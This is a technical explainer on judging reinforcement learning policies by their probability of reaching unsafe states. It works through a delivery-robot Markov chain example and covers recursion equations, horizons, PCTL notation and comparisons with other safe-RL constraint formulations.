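# Measuring the safety of reinforcement learning policies by the probability of reaching unsafe states

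## Policies, random outcomes and unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists robotics, board games, traffic signals, finance and chemical processes among its applications. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives, for each state of the world, either the action to take or the probability of each possible action.

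A policy that earns a high average reward can still occasionally make a robot fall down a flight of stairs. One way to judge a policy's safety is to set the reward aside, list the states that must not occur (the unsafe set, U), and find the probability that a run of the policy enters U at least once. This is the reach probability, p. A designer can then compare p with δ, the highest probability they will accept.

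### States, actions and trajectories

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the interaction between agent and environment as a loop in discrete time steps. At step t, the agent observes the state s<sub>t</sub> and takes an action a<sub>t</sub>. The environment then moves to a new state s<sub>t+1</sub> and gives a reward. The sequence of states and actions in one run, s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub> and so on, is called a trajectory.

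For example, a delivery robot in an office building can be in one of four states: in a corridor (C), at the edge of a staircase (E), at the depot where it drops off its parcel (D), or fallen at the bottom of the stairs (F). In the corridor, it has two possible actions: taking the short route, which passes close to the stairs, or the long route, which mostly avoids them. The reward might be a bonus for reaching the depot, minus a small penalty for each step. The floor is slippery and people get in the way, so the same action in the same state does not always have the same result.

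A Markov decision process is the standard model of such a situation. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so how the robot reached the corridor doesn't affect them.

That last condition is strong, and the designer has to make it true by including enough information in the description of a state. If a robot brakes badly when its battery is weak, the state should include the battery level. Without it, the single state "corridor" covers both robots that brake well and robots that do not, and any probability of a fall calculated from it may be wrong for both.

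The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards in a run. Later rewards usually count for less, because the reward at step t is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35.

### A fixed policy leaves a Markov chain

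In a Markov decision process, the probability that the robot falls depends on which route it takes, and the model doesn't specify the route. The model alone therefore determines only a range of probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses the bottom of this range, the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve from a given starting point.

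Fix the policy, and the choice disappears. What remains is a Markov chain: a set of states with one probability for each move between them and no decisions left to make. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, give the general rule for obtaining it. For a policy π that looks only at the current state, it comes to

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

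where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. In words: average the transition probabilities of the actions, weighting each action by how often the policy takes it.

One policy for the delivery robot always takes the short route from the corridor, and another always takes the long route. These policies give the following chains.

| Policy | Current state | Next: C | Next: E | Next: D | Next: F |
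|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Short route | E | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Long route | C | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Long route | E | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Either | D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either | F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1. From the corridor, a step on the short route takes the robot to the depot half the time and to the edge of the stairs one time in ten; otherwise the robot stays in the corridor. Under both policies, a robot at the edge gets back to the corridor nine times in ten and falls one time in ten. The rows for D and F show that the run is over.

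A policy may also choose between actions at random. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at every step in the corridor to choose a route. By the formula, it then has a 0.35 probability of moving to the depot, 0.055 of moving to the edge and 0.595 of staying where it is. Each figure is the average of those for the two routes.

A policy with memory may need more states. For example, a robot might take the short route until it first reaches the edge of the stairs, and the long route from then on. Its next move from the corridor then depends on whether it has been at the edge, so the four states no longer form a Markov chain. Ohlmann and colleagues handle the general case by using whole histories as the states of the chain. For this robot, it is enough to split the corridor into "corridor, never yet at the edge" and "corridor, has been at the edge", which gives a larger Markov chain.

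Given the chain and the starting state, the probability of any trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities. Under the short-route policy, a robot that starts in the corridor goes to the edge and straight down the stairs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Under the long-route policy, the probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The reach probabilities also include trajectories in which the robot lingers in the corridor, or visits the edge and recovers several times, before it falls. The long route is ten times less likely to lead to the edge in any one step, but it is not necessarily ten times safer over a whole run, because it keeps the robot in the corridor for longer and each extra step is another chance to move to the edge.

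All the same, the question now has exactly one answer. As *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) puts it in formal terms, a Markov chain with a given starting state fixes a unique probability measure over infinite runs. The runs that enter U at some point form a definite collection, and p is the probability of that collection. (This holds whether or not anybody knows the transition probabilities. A learning program normally does not know them, and then p is a definite number that somebody still has to estimate.)

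The probability p also depends on the horizon T, the number of steps over which it is measured, which may be unlimited. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical requirement that the agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. The choice of T alone can determine whether a policy counts as safe. With T = 1, a delivery robot that starts in the corridor cannot fall under any policy, because a fall takes at least two steps.

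### Marking the unsafe set

The transition probabilities don't indicate that falling down the stairs is bad. In the table, F looks much like D because the robot never leaves either state once it enters, so someone has to label F as unsafe. Gu and colleagues attribute to Hans and colleagues a definition of safety in which humans label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state.

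For the delivery robot, U contains the single state F. In other problems, the designer defines U by a rule instead of a list. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) uses both methods. One of its examples is a grid world, where the designer can list the unsafe squares. Another is a tank of liquid whose level must stay within an interval, so every level outside the interval is unsafe.

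The designer has to decide which states belong in U. E, the edge of the staircase, is not in U, because nothing bad has happened to a robot standing there. The danger of the edge still affects p through the 0.1 probability of falling from it. A more cautious designer could put E in U as well. p would then be larger, but it would measure the probability of near misses as well as falls.

Designers usually treat an unsafe state as the end of the run. Often this is realistic. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Designers can also end the run when recovery is possible, because the reach probability p depends only on whether the run enters U at least once. They can replace everything after the first entry with a loop, in which the state repeats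 with probability 1, without changing p. This removes any record of how many violations there were or whether the robot recovered, so a designer who cares about those things needs a different measure.

Ending the run when the robot falls does not by itself penalize the fall. Suppose the reward is −1 for every step until the run ends, with no bonus for reaching the depot. A robot that falls down the stairs on its second step gets a return of −2, which is better than the −10 for a robot that delivers its parcel in ten steps. To correct this, the designer has to add a penalty for falling or count falls separately, which is the purpose of p.

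The marking covers only the dangers that someone thought of. García and Fernández point out that an agent learning by random exploration, without outside knowledge, has to visit an undesirable state before it can be labelled as undesirable, and that visit may already cause damage. Outside knowledge helps, but a designer might still include a state in the model and fail to see that it is harmful. Once somebody notices the omission, it is easy to repair by adding the state to U and recalculating p.

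The problem is worse when the model has no state for the danger. Suppose the delivery robot sometimes stops in front of a fire door. In the four-state model, this counts as "corridor", like any other moment in the corridor, so the designer has no separate state to mark as unsafe. Marking C itself would be useless, since the robot starts there and every run would count as unsafe. Someone has to add a new state and work out the new transition probabilities. Until then, p can be zero for a robot that blocks the fire door every day. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez make a similar point about objectives: an agent cannot be safe if the objective it is given differs from the true one, however good its algorithm. Likewise, an error in the unsafe set U carries over into p, and calculating p more accurately will not remove it.

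### Where the measure came from

Researchers worried about risk in sequential decisions long before anyone proposed measuring it by the probability of reaching unsafe states. At first they mostly defined risk in terms of the return. In 1972, Howard and Matheson replaced the return with an exponential function of it. According to García and Fernández, maximising this function is roughly equivalent to maximising the average return adjusted for its variance, so a cautious decision-maker accepts a lower average return for less variance. In 1994, Heger looked at the worst case instead. In an example of his that García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an average return of 311 but can return as little as 44, while another always returns 310 (these figures omit a small term common to both policies). Judged by the worst case, the second policy is much better, although its average return is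 slightly lower.

Neither approach suits the delivery robot very well. If a fall is the worst possible outcome, the short and long routes are equal under the worst-case criterion, because a fall is possible on both, even though it is rarer on one of them. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, considered the worst-case approach too restrictive in general. Variance measures how much the results differ from one another, not how bad they are, so a policy that made the robot fall down the stairs in the same way on every run would have zero variance.

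Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined risk by the states a policy reaches rather than by its return. He assumed that a Markov decision process contains certain "fatal states" and defined a policy's risk as the probability of entering one, noting that this differed from the field's usual meaning of risk. He then sought the best policy among those whose risk is below a user-set threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) developed the idea using the term "error states", which they described as states that are undesirable or dangerous to enter.

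Their motive for keeping the two quantities apart is easiest to see in a chemical plant. The reward there is the yield, and the yield has a natural unit. An explosion does not come in that unit. To fold it into the reward, the engineer would have to say how many tonnes of product an explosion is worth, and the policy that comes out of the training would depend on the figure. With a separate criterion for risk, the engineer states only the largest acceptable probability of an explosion. It is true that Geibel's algorithm works internally with a weighted combination of return and risk, so an exchange rate of sorts does reappear. But the algorithm adjusts the weight itself in its search for a policy that meets the threshold, and nobody has to supply it in advance. (Whether a designer can really avoid putting a price on harm in this way is disputed.)

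Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledged similar ideas outside reinforcement learning. Control engineers were already working with chance constraints, which require a process to stay within its permitted range with at least a stated probability. Li and colleagues published work of this kind in 2002. In automated planning, the program BURIDAN searched for plans that would reach their goal with at least a given probability, which is much the same problem with a goal in place of a danger. Fulkerson and colleagues published related planning work in 1998.

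The measure is commonly used today, especially by researchers who apply formal verification to learned policies. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) illustrates the use of Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in Markov models, with a query that checks whether a system's probability of reaching an unsafe state is less than 0.1. Ohlmann and colleagues object that most existing methods for constructing safe controllers can handle only requirements of this form, and they set out to allow more complicated ones.

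## How the probability of reaching an unsafe state is defined and calculated

Fix a policy and start a run in state s. The reach probability from s is

$$p(s) = P(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \ge 0 \mid s_0 = s).$$

Time 0 counts, so p(s) = 1 for a run that starts inside U.

A policy has a separate probability p of reaching an unsafe state from each starting state. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, 11 of the 36 squares are unsafe ("error states"), and each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. They set the limit δ on p at 0.13. Under the policy with the highest return, p exceeds the limit on two of the other 25 squares, both next to the dangerous border. Under the policy with the lowest risk, p is below the limit on all 25, and the average return is slightly lower (0.442 against 0.46).

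If a run can start in several states, the designer has to decide how to combine their values of p. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) require p to stay within the limit from every possible starting state, so even the highest value must meet it. Averaging over the starting states would be more lenient, because a dangerous start that rarely occurs hardly changes the average.

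Bacci and Parker also limit the number of steps. With a horizon of T steps, the definition becomes

$$p_T(s) = P(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T \mid s_0 = s).$$

As T grows, p<sub>T</sub>(s) can only rise or stay the same, and it approaches p(s).

A run can also have a natural end instead of a fixed number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) uses the probability that a run enters the unsafe set before it reaches a goal. It calls a state "p-safe" if this probability is at most p, the permitted limit written as δ here. For the delivery robot, the goal is the depot D, where its run ends, so "falls before reaching the depot" and "ever falls" have the same probability. They would differ for a robot that left the depot to fetch another parcel, because "ever falls" would also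 include falls on later deliveries.

### A cost that a run can pay only once

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate expected sums of rewards or costs. Geibel and Wysotzki wrote p, the probability of reaching an unsafe state, as an expected sum too, so the same algorithms can estimate it.

They add one extra state, η, which follows every end state. Moving from an error state to η costs 1, and every other move costs 0. A delivery robot that goes from the corridor to the edge, falls, and then moves to η pays 0, 0 and 1. A robot that delivers its parcel pays nothing at any step. The total cost of a run is therefore 1 if the run enters U and 0 if it doesn't. The average of such a quantity equals the probability that it is 1, since 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. So

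$$p(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where c<sub>t</sub> is the cost at step t. The sum has no discount factor. With γ below 1, a late fall would cost less than an early one, and the total would no longer be a probability of falling.

Penalizing the robot when it leaves the unsafe state, rather than when it enters, gives the correct reach probability for every starting state. A run that starts at the bottom of the stairs is already in F and never enters it, so a penalty on entry would give that run a total of 0, although its reach probability is 1.

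When p is written in this form, a learning program can estimate it without knowing the transition probabilities. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm estimates the return and the risk of each action in each state, and updates both estimates from the same observed steps.

The construction relies on the run ending at the first violation. If the run continues, the level in a tank of liquid may leave the permitted interval, come back and leave again, and a charge of 1 for every departure would add up to 2. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) solves this by adding one bit of memory to the state. The bit starts at 1 and switches permanently to 0 after the first visit to U. Multiplying each charge by the bit cancels every charge after the first, so the total is again 0 or 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety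 Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) uses the same method. The larger state still has the Markov property, because the next value of the bit depends only on the current state and the current bit.

### One equation for each state

If the transition probabilities are known, there is no need to sample runs at all. Suppose the robot is in the corridor and takes one step. Wherever it lands, the probability of a fall from then on depends only on the new state, because of the Markov property. The probability from the corridor must therefore be the average of the probabilities from the possible next states, weighted by how likely the robot is to move to each. Written out for every kind of state:

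$$p(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in U \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a safe end state} \\ \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, p(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This recursion gives one linear equation per state. On the short route, the robot's equations are

$$p(C) = 0.4\,p(C) + 0.1\,p(E) + 0.5 \times 0$$

$$p(E) = 0.9\,p(C) + 0.1 \times 1.$$

Subtracting 0.4 p(C) from both sides of the first equation gives 0.6 p(C) = 0.1 p(E), so p(E) = 6 p(C). Substituting this into the second equation gives 6 p(C) = 0.9 p(C) + 0.1, so p(C) = 0.1 / 5.1 = 1/51, or 1.96%. The probability from the edge is p(E) = 6/51 = 2/17, or 11.8%.

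On the long route, the corridor equation changes to p(C) = 0.79 p(C) + 0.01 p(E), so p(E) is 21 times p(C). The result is p(C) = 0.1 / 20.1 = 1/201, or 0.50%, and p(E) = 21/201, or 10.4%.

Adding up the probabilities of the different ways the robot can fall confirms the answer for the short route. Cameron (2022), in *Markov Chains*, solves a similar puzzle about a particle wandering along the edges of a cube, first with equations and then with this kind of sum. For the robot, every stay in the corridor ends at the edge with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 and at the depot otherwise. The robot therefore falls on its first visit to the edge with probability 1/6 × 0.1 = 1/60. It survives each visit and returns to the edge with probability 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15, so each further visit adds 0.15 times as much to the probability of falling as the one before. The total probability of falling is (1/60) / (1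 − 0.15) = 1/51.

The count also shows that about 85% of the falls happen on the first visit to the edge, so becoming careful only after that visit prevents few of them. The policy with memory from the previous section uses the short route until the robot first reaches the edge and the long route afterwards. Its reach probability is 1.74%, only slightly lower than the 1.96% for a robot that does not change route after reaching the edge.

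The long route is about four times safer per delivery, rather than ten, because the robot spends longer on the way. Cameron also gives a recursion for the average length of a run. This length is 0 at the end states, and at any other state it is 1 plus the average of the lengths from the next states. A run averages 2.2 steps on the short route and 5.0 on the long one. Dividing each reach probability by the average length gives about 0.9% per step for the short route and 0.1% for the long one, so the long route is about nine times safer per step.

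If the robot chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin at every step in the corridor, p is 1.55%, which is higher than 1.23%, the midpoint between the values for the two routes. This is because the short route takes the robot out of the corridor faster, so about three quarters of its departures happen on steps where it is following the short route.

Mazumdar and colleagues use an equivalent formula that shows more clearly which states create the risk. For each state visited during a run, they take the probability of moving into U on the next step, then add up these one-step risks. The expected total is the probability of entering U before the goal. The robot can fall only from the edge, where the one-step risk is 0.1, so p is 0.1 times the expected number of visits to the edge. On the short route, the robot makes about 0.196 visits per delivery. A designer can reduce p by making those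 visits rarer, as the long route does, or less dangerous. For example, a railing that halved the risk at the edge would reduce the short route's p from 1/51 to 1/101. This is slightly more than half the original value because a robot saved by the railing goes back to the corridor and may visit the edge again.

### Why the smallest solution is the right one

The equations for the robot had a single solution because they set p(D) to 0. If a programmer forgets this and treats the depot as an ordinary state, its equation becomes p(D) = p(D), which any number satisfies. This happens because the robot stays at the depot forever, so the average over its next states is p(D). If p(D) = d, the corridor equation gives p(C) = (1 + 50d)/51, so d = 0 gives the correct 1/51, d = 0.5 gives about 51%, and d = 1 makes a fall certain.

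If the equations fix p only on U, setting p to 1 in every state always solves them, as Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one.

Cameron's proof of this is short. Take any non-negative solution x, and replace each value on the right-hand side of an equation by its own equation. After n rounds of substitution,

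$$x(s) = P(\text{the run enters } U \text{ within } n \text{ steps}) + \text{a remainder}.$$

The remainder is a weighted sum of values of x in states outside U, so it cannot be negative. Hence x(s) is at least p<sub>n</sub>(s) for every n, and therefore at least p(s). Since p also solves the equations, it is the smallest solution. In any larger solution, part of the remainder persists as n grows. This part comes from runs that stay outside U forever, which are treated as if some of them eventually entered U.

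The equations can also have more than one solution when a run keeps moving between states. Suppose the robot gets into a lift that travels between two floors forever. The equation for each floor sets its unknown equal to the other floor's, so any probability satisfies both equations if it is the same for both floors. The correct probability is 0, because the robot never falls, and 0 is also the smallest solution.

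If a model has finitely many states and the policy is fixed, setting p to 0 at every state from which no sequence of possible moves leads to U leaves the equations with exactly one solution. Finding those states requires only the list of possible moves, not their probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues use this uniqueness.

With infinitely many states, this repair can fail. Cameron's example is a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time against an infinitely rich casino. Say the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.6, and let x be the probability of eventual ruin. A gambler with two dollars is ruined by losing one dollar overall and then another, which has probability x². So x = 0.4 + 0.6x², and the solutions are 1 and 2/3. There is no state to set to 0, since a long enough losing streak can ruin the gambler from any sum. The smallest-solution rule still applies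 and gives 2/3.

### Counting a limited number of steps

For a finite horizon, the question of which solution to choose does not arise. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in U and 0 everywhere else. With T steps left, Bacci and Parker's recursion takes the average over the next states with T − 1 steps left:

$$p_T(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, p_{T-1}(s') \quad \text{for } s \notin U.$$

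On the short route with one step left, p<sub>1</sub>(C) = 0 and p<sub>1</sub>(E) = 0.1. With two steps left, p<sub>2</sub>(C) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and p<sub>2</sub>(E) is still 0.1. With three steps left, p<sub>3</sub>(C) = 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.014. Repeating the calculation for more steps and for both routes gives the following probabilities of a fall from the corridor.

| Horizon T | Short route | Long route | Short route ÷ long route |
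|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.0140 | 0.0018 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.0165 | 0.0024 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 0.0195 | 0.0043 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.0196 | 0.0050 | 3.9 |

A short horizon makes the long route look safer than it is. After ten steps, nearly every run on the short route has ended, while a robot on the long route may well still be in the corridor, with some of its risk ahead of it. Comparing the policies over two steps would suggest that the long route is ten times safer, which overstates its advantage for a whole delivery by a factor of more than two.

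The same calculation can also be used to find p for an unlimited horizon. Solving all the equations exactly can be slow in a model with millions of states, so programs often repeat the recursion until the values barely change. If the values start at 0 outside U, they rise towards the smallest solution, which is the correct one. Every intermediate value is either exact or too low, so stopping early could make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

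Chatterjee and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by running the recursion a second time, starting from 1 and working down. This works only after the program has dealt with loops like the depot and the lift, because otherwise the upper values can stay too high. The true probability always lies between the two sequences. For the short route, with p(D) set to 0, p(C) is between 0.0195 and 0.0223 after ten rounds. The program stops when the gap is small enough, typically one millionth.

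### How risk accumulates

The delivery robot's risk levels off because its runs end. Many policies have no such end, or they start a new run as soon as the last one is over. Suppose each step carries the same probability q of entering U, whatever happened before. The policy gets through n steps safely with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, so

$$p_n = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With q = 0.0001, p<sub>n</sub> is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000. Multiplying q by n gives 10% and 100%. This product is a good approximation of p<sub>n</sub> when it is small, and it is never lower than p<sub>n</sub>.

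The formula also works with whole runs in place of steps. Suppose the robot makes 50 deliveries, each starting in the corridor, and one delivery does not affect the next (dependence between runs can change the result). The probability of at least one fall is 1 − (50/51)<sup>50</sup>, or about 63%, on the short route and 1 − (200/201)<sup>50</sup>, or about 22%, on the long route. At 20 deliveries a day, the short route's 1.96% probability of a fall per delivery means a fall every two or three days on average.

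The long route is ten times safer over the first two steps, four times safer over one delivery and less than three times safer over 50 deliveries. As the number of deliveries grows, the ratio between the two robots' probabilities of falling approaches 1, because both become almost certain to have fallen at least once.

A reach probability means little without its horizon and its unit. If a robot has a 1% probability of an accident per hour and works around the clock, it has a 21% probability of an accident in a day. If the 1% covers ten years of continuous work, the risk per hour is about one in nine million. A probability per step also requires the length of a step, which depends on the model. If the probability of a violation is q = 0.0001 per step, the probability of a violation within 10,000 steps is 63%. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in 17 minutes,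 while one that makes a decision every minute takes about a week.

Over an unlimited horizon, any constant risk per step above zero gives p = 1, so p is the same for a policy that fails once in ten steps and one that fails once in a billion. An unlimited horizon is informative only if runs end or the risk fades quickly enough. For instance, if a fault causes an accident with probability 1% on the first day, and half as much on each following day, the total probability stays below 2% however long the machine operates. The gambler with favourable odds is similar, since ruin becomes less likely as the winnings grow.

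Mazumdar and colleagues argue against fixed horizons because risk accumulates over time. A policy can satisfy its limit over the chosen number of steps and still visit an unsafe state eventually. They prefer to stop counting when the run reaches the goal or the unsafe set. This is sensible for a task like a delivery, because nobody has to guess how many steps it will take. But risk still accumulates across tasks, so a robot that meets the limit on every delivery will eventually fall if it keeps making deliveries and the risk of each one stays the same.

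A designer can set a limit for the whole period of interest and calculate the limit for each delivery from it. If the robot is to make 5,000 deliveries with at most a 1% probability of any fall, the probability of a fall on each delivery must be at most 1 − 0.99<sup>1/5000</sup>, or about two in a million. Even on the long route, the probability is roughly 2,500 times that limit.

### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

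Programs that check policies need the requirement in a precise notation. The usual choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about how likely a run is to have some property. The requirement that the policy enters U within T steps with probability at most δ looks like this:

$$P_{\le \delta}\,[\, F^{\le T}\ \textit{unsafe} \,]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
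| P | the probability, over all runs from the current state, that the statement in brackets is true |
| ≤ δ | this probability must be at most δ |
| [ ] | enclose a statement that is either true or false of a single run |
| F | "eventually": the run reaches a state where what follows is true |
| ≤ T | it does so within T steps; without this part, the horizon is unlimited |
| *unsafe* | a label on every state in U |

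The complete formula is true in a state if the probability of the runs it describes lies in a stated interval, here from 0 to δ, and false otherwise. This follows the general definition in Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. For the robot on the short route, P<sub>≤0.02</sub> [ F *unsafe* ] is true in the corridor, where p is 0.0196, and false at the edge. With a horizon of 3, P<sub>≤0.015</sub> [ F<sup>≤3</sup> *unsafe* ] is true in the corridor, but it becomes false if the horizon is 4. Some authors, including Bacci and Parker, write a diamond, ◊, instead of F.

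The notation also uses G for "always" and ¬ for "not". Staying out of U for T steps is the opposite of entering it within T steps, so P<sub>≥1−δ</sub> [ G<sup>≤T</sup> ¬*unsafe* ] expresses the same requirement.

In the formula P<sub>≤δ</sub> [ ¬*goal* U *unsafe* ], U means "until" and does not refer to the unsafe set. The statement in brackets is true of a run that reaches an unsafe state without first visiting the goal, so the formula puts an upper bound of δ on the probability that Mazumdar and colleagues use.

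The formulas look much the same when typed into a program. In PRISM, which calculates probabilities in Markov models as Storm does, the query `P=? [ F "error" ]` returns the probability of reaching an error state, and `P>0.5 [ F "error" ]` returns true or false. If the model has several starting states, the first query returns the range of probabilities across them, and the second returns true only if the probability exceeds 0.5 from every one. The limit and the horizon can be named constants, so a user can change them without rewriting the formula. An example in PRISM's *Properties Files* is `P<p [ F<=T x=k ]`, where the limit p is set to 0.01 and T is the horizon.

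The formula does not include a unit of time. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, the bound after F counts transitions in a discrete-time model and measures elapsed time in a continuous-time model. `F<=7` therefore means within seven transitions in the first and within seven time units in the second. Converting either into minutes requires knowing how the model was built.

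## How this probability differs from other measures used in safe reinforcement learning

Most safe reinforcement learning algorithms try to keep the average total cost of a run, rather than p, below a threshold. This total is the sum of the costs that the designer assigns to undesirable steps. As shown in the previous section, p is an average of this kind when each run incurs a cost at most once. Ordinary cost functions assign a cost to every unsafe step, so the average depends on how long a policy stays in U as well as how often it reaches U.

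### The main formulations

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of stating a safety requirement. In each case, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that meet the requirement. One of the most popular requirements limits the expected cumulative cost:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \xi.$$

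Here c<sub>t</sub> is the cost at step t, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a threshold the designer chooses. Unlike δ, ξ is an amount of cost and may be greater than 1. The formula has the same form as the expected return, so algorithms that maximise reward need little change to handle it.

If the cost is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere, this becomes a limit on discounted visits to unsafe states:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t \in U)\right] \le \xi,$$

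where 𝟙(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A joint chance constraint limits p itself:

$$P(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta.$$

A per-step constraint, E[c<sub>t</sub>] ≤ ξ<sub>t</sub> for every t, limits the expected cost at each step separately. If the cost is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere, E[c<sub>t</sub>] is the probability that the agent is in U at step t.

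The other formulations are almost-sure constraints, which must hold with probability 1. They limit either the total cost of a run or the cost of each step. Wachi and colleagues list two versions of the per-step constraint, one with a fixed threshold and one with a threshold that changes over time, like the speed limit along a road.

The table shows what each requirement guarantees about p<sub>T</sub> when the cost is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere. With this cost, the expected cumulative cost is the same as the discounted visits to U.

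| Formulation | Requirement | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted visits | E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> c<sub>t</sub>] ≤ ξ | p<sub>T</sub> ≤ ξ / γ<sup>T</sup> |
| Joint chance constraint | P(some c<sub>t</sub> = 1) ≤ δ | p<sub>T</sub> ≤ δ |
| Per-step constraint | E[c<sub>t</sub>] ≤ ξ<sub>t</sub> for every t | p<sub>T</sub> ≤ Σ ξ<sub>t</sub> |
| Almost-sure, total cost | P(Σ γ<sup>t</sup> c<sub>t</sub> ≤ ξ) = 1 | p<sub>T</sub> = 0 if ξ < γ<sup>T</sup>, otherwise none |
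| Almost-sure, each step | P(c<sub>t</sub> ≤ ξ<sub>t</sub>) = 1 for every t | p<sub>T</sub> = 0 if every ξ<sub>t</sub> < 1 |

Without discounting, the requirements can be ordered so that each implies the next. If p<sub>T</sub> = 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0 and therefore at most δ. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so is p<sub>T</sub>. If p<sub>T</sub> is at most δ, so is the probability of being in U at any one step. The reverse implications hold only when δ = 0, which makes all of these requirements equivalent.

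The phrase "almost sure" can be misleading here, because an almost-sure limit on the total undiscounted cost ensures almost-sure safety (p = 0) only if the limit is below the cost of a single unsafe step. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 3 allows a policy that spends three steps in U on every run, so p can be 1.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that per-step constraints can express limits on the total. The threshold at each step is the remaining allowance. For an almost-sure limit, a program can track this allowance during the run. For a limit on the average, the threshold is the average remaining allowance, which depends on the policy, so the designer cannot specify it in advance.

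### Why p is at most the expected number of unsafe steps

Let N be the number of steps in U between step 0 and step T. A run that stays out of U has N = 0, and any other run has N of at least 1. So 𝟙(N ≥ 1) ≤ N in every run, and averaging both sides over runs gives p<sub>T</sub> ≤ E[N]. Written step by step, the proof is

$$p_T = P\left(\bigcup_{t=0}^{T} \{s_t \in U\}\right) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} P(s_t \in U) = E[N].$$

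The inequality is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sum can be larger because it counts a run once for every unsafe step in it. The last equality holds because the probability of being in U at step t is the average of 𝟙(s<sub>t</sub> ∈ U). Wachi and colleagues take the argument from a 2015 paper by Ono and colleagues on robotic space exploration.

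The size of the gap follows from an exact formula:

$$E[N] = p_T \times E[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The expected number of unsafe steps is p<sub>T</sub> times the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any. Suppose one policy spends 100 steps in U in 1% of its runs and never enters U otherwise, while another spends exactly one step there in every run. Both average one unsafe step per run, but p<sub>T</sub> is 1% for the first policy and 100% for the second. An algorithm that uses only the average cannot distinguish the two policies. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object to cumulative limits because these can allow violations in every run as long as the total is small enough. Their example is autonomous driving, where a single collision is already unacceptable.

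A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can also be too strict. If the delivery robot falls, it lies at the bottom of the stairs for the rest of the horizon, and each of those steps counts as unsafe. Over ten steps, p is 0.0195 on the short route, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.154. On the long route, p is 0.0043 and the expected number is 0.027. With a limit of 0.02, both routes satisfy the joint chance constraint, but neither satisfies the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. If the run ends at the fall, the number of unsafe steps N is 0 or 1, so its expected value equals p.

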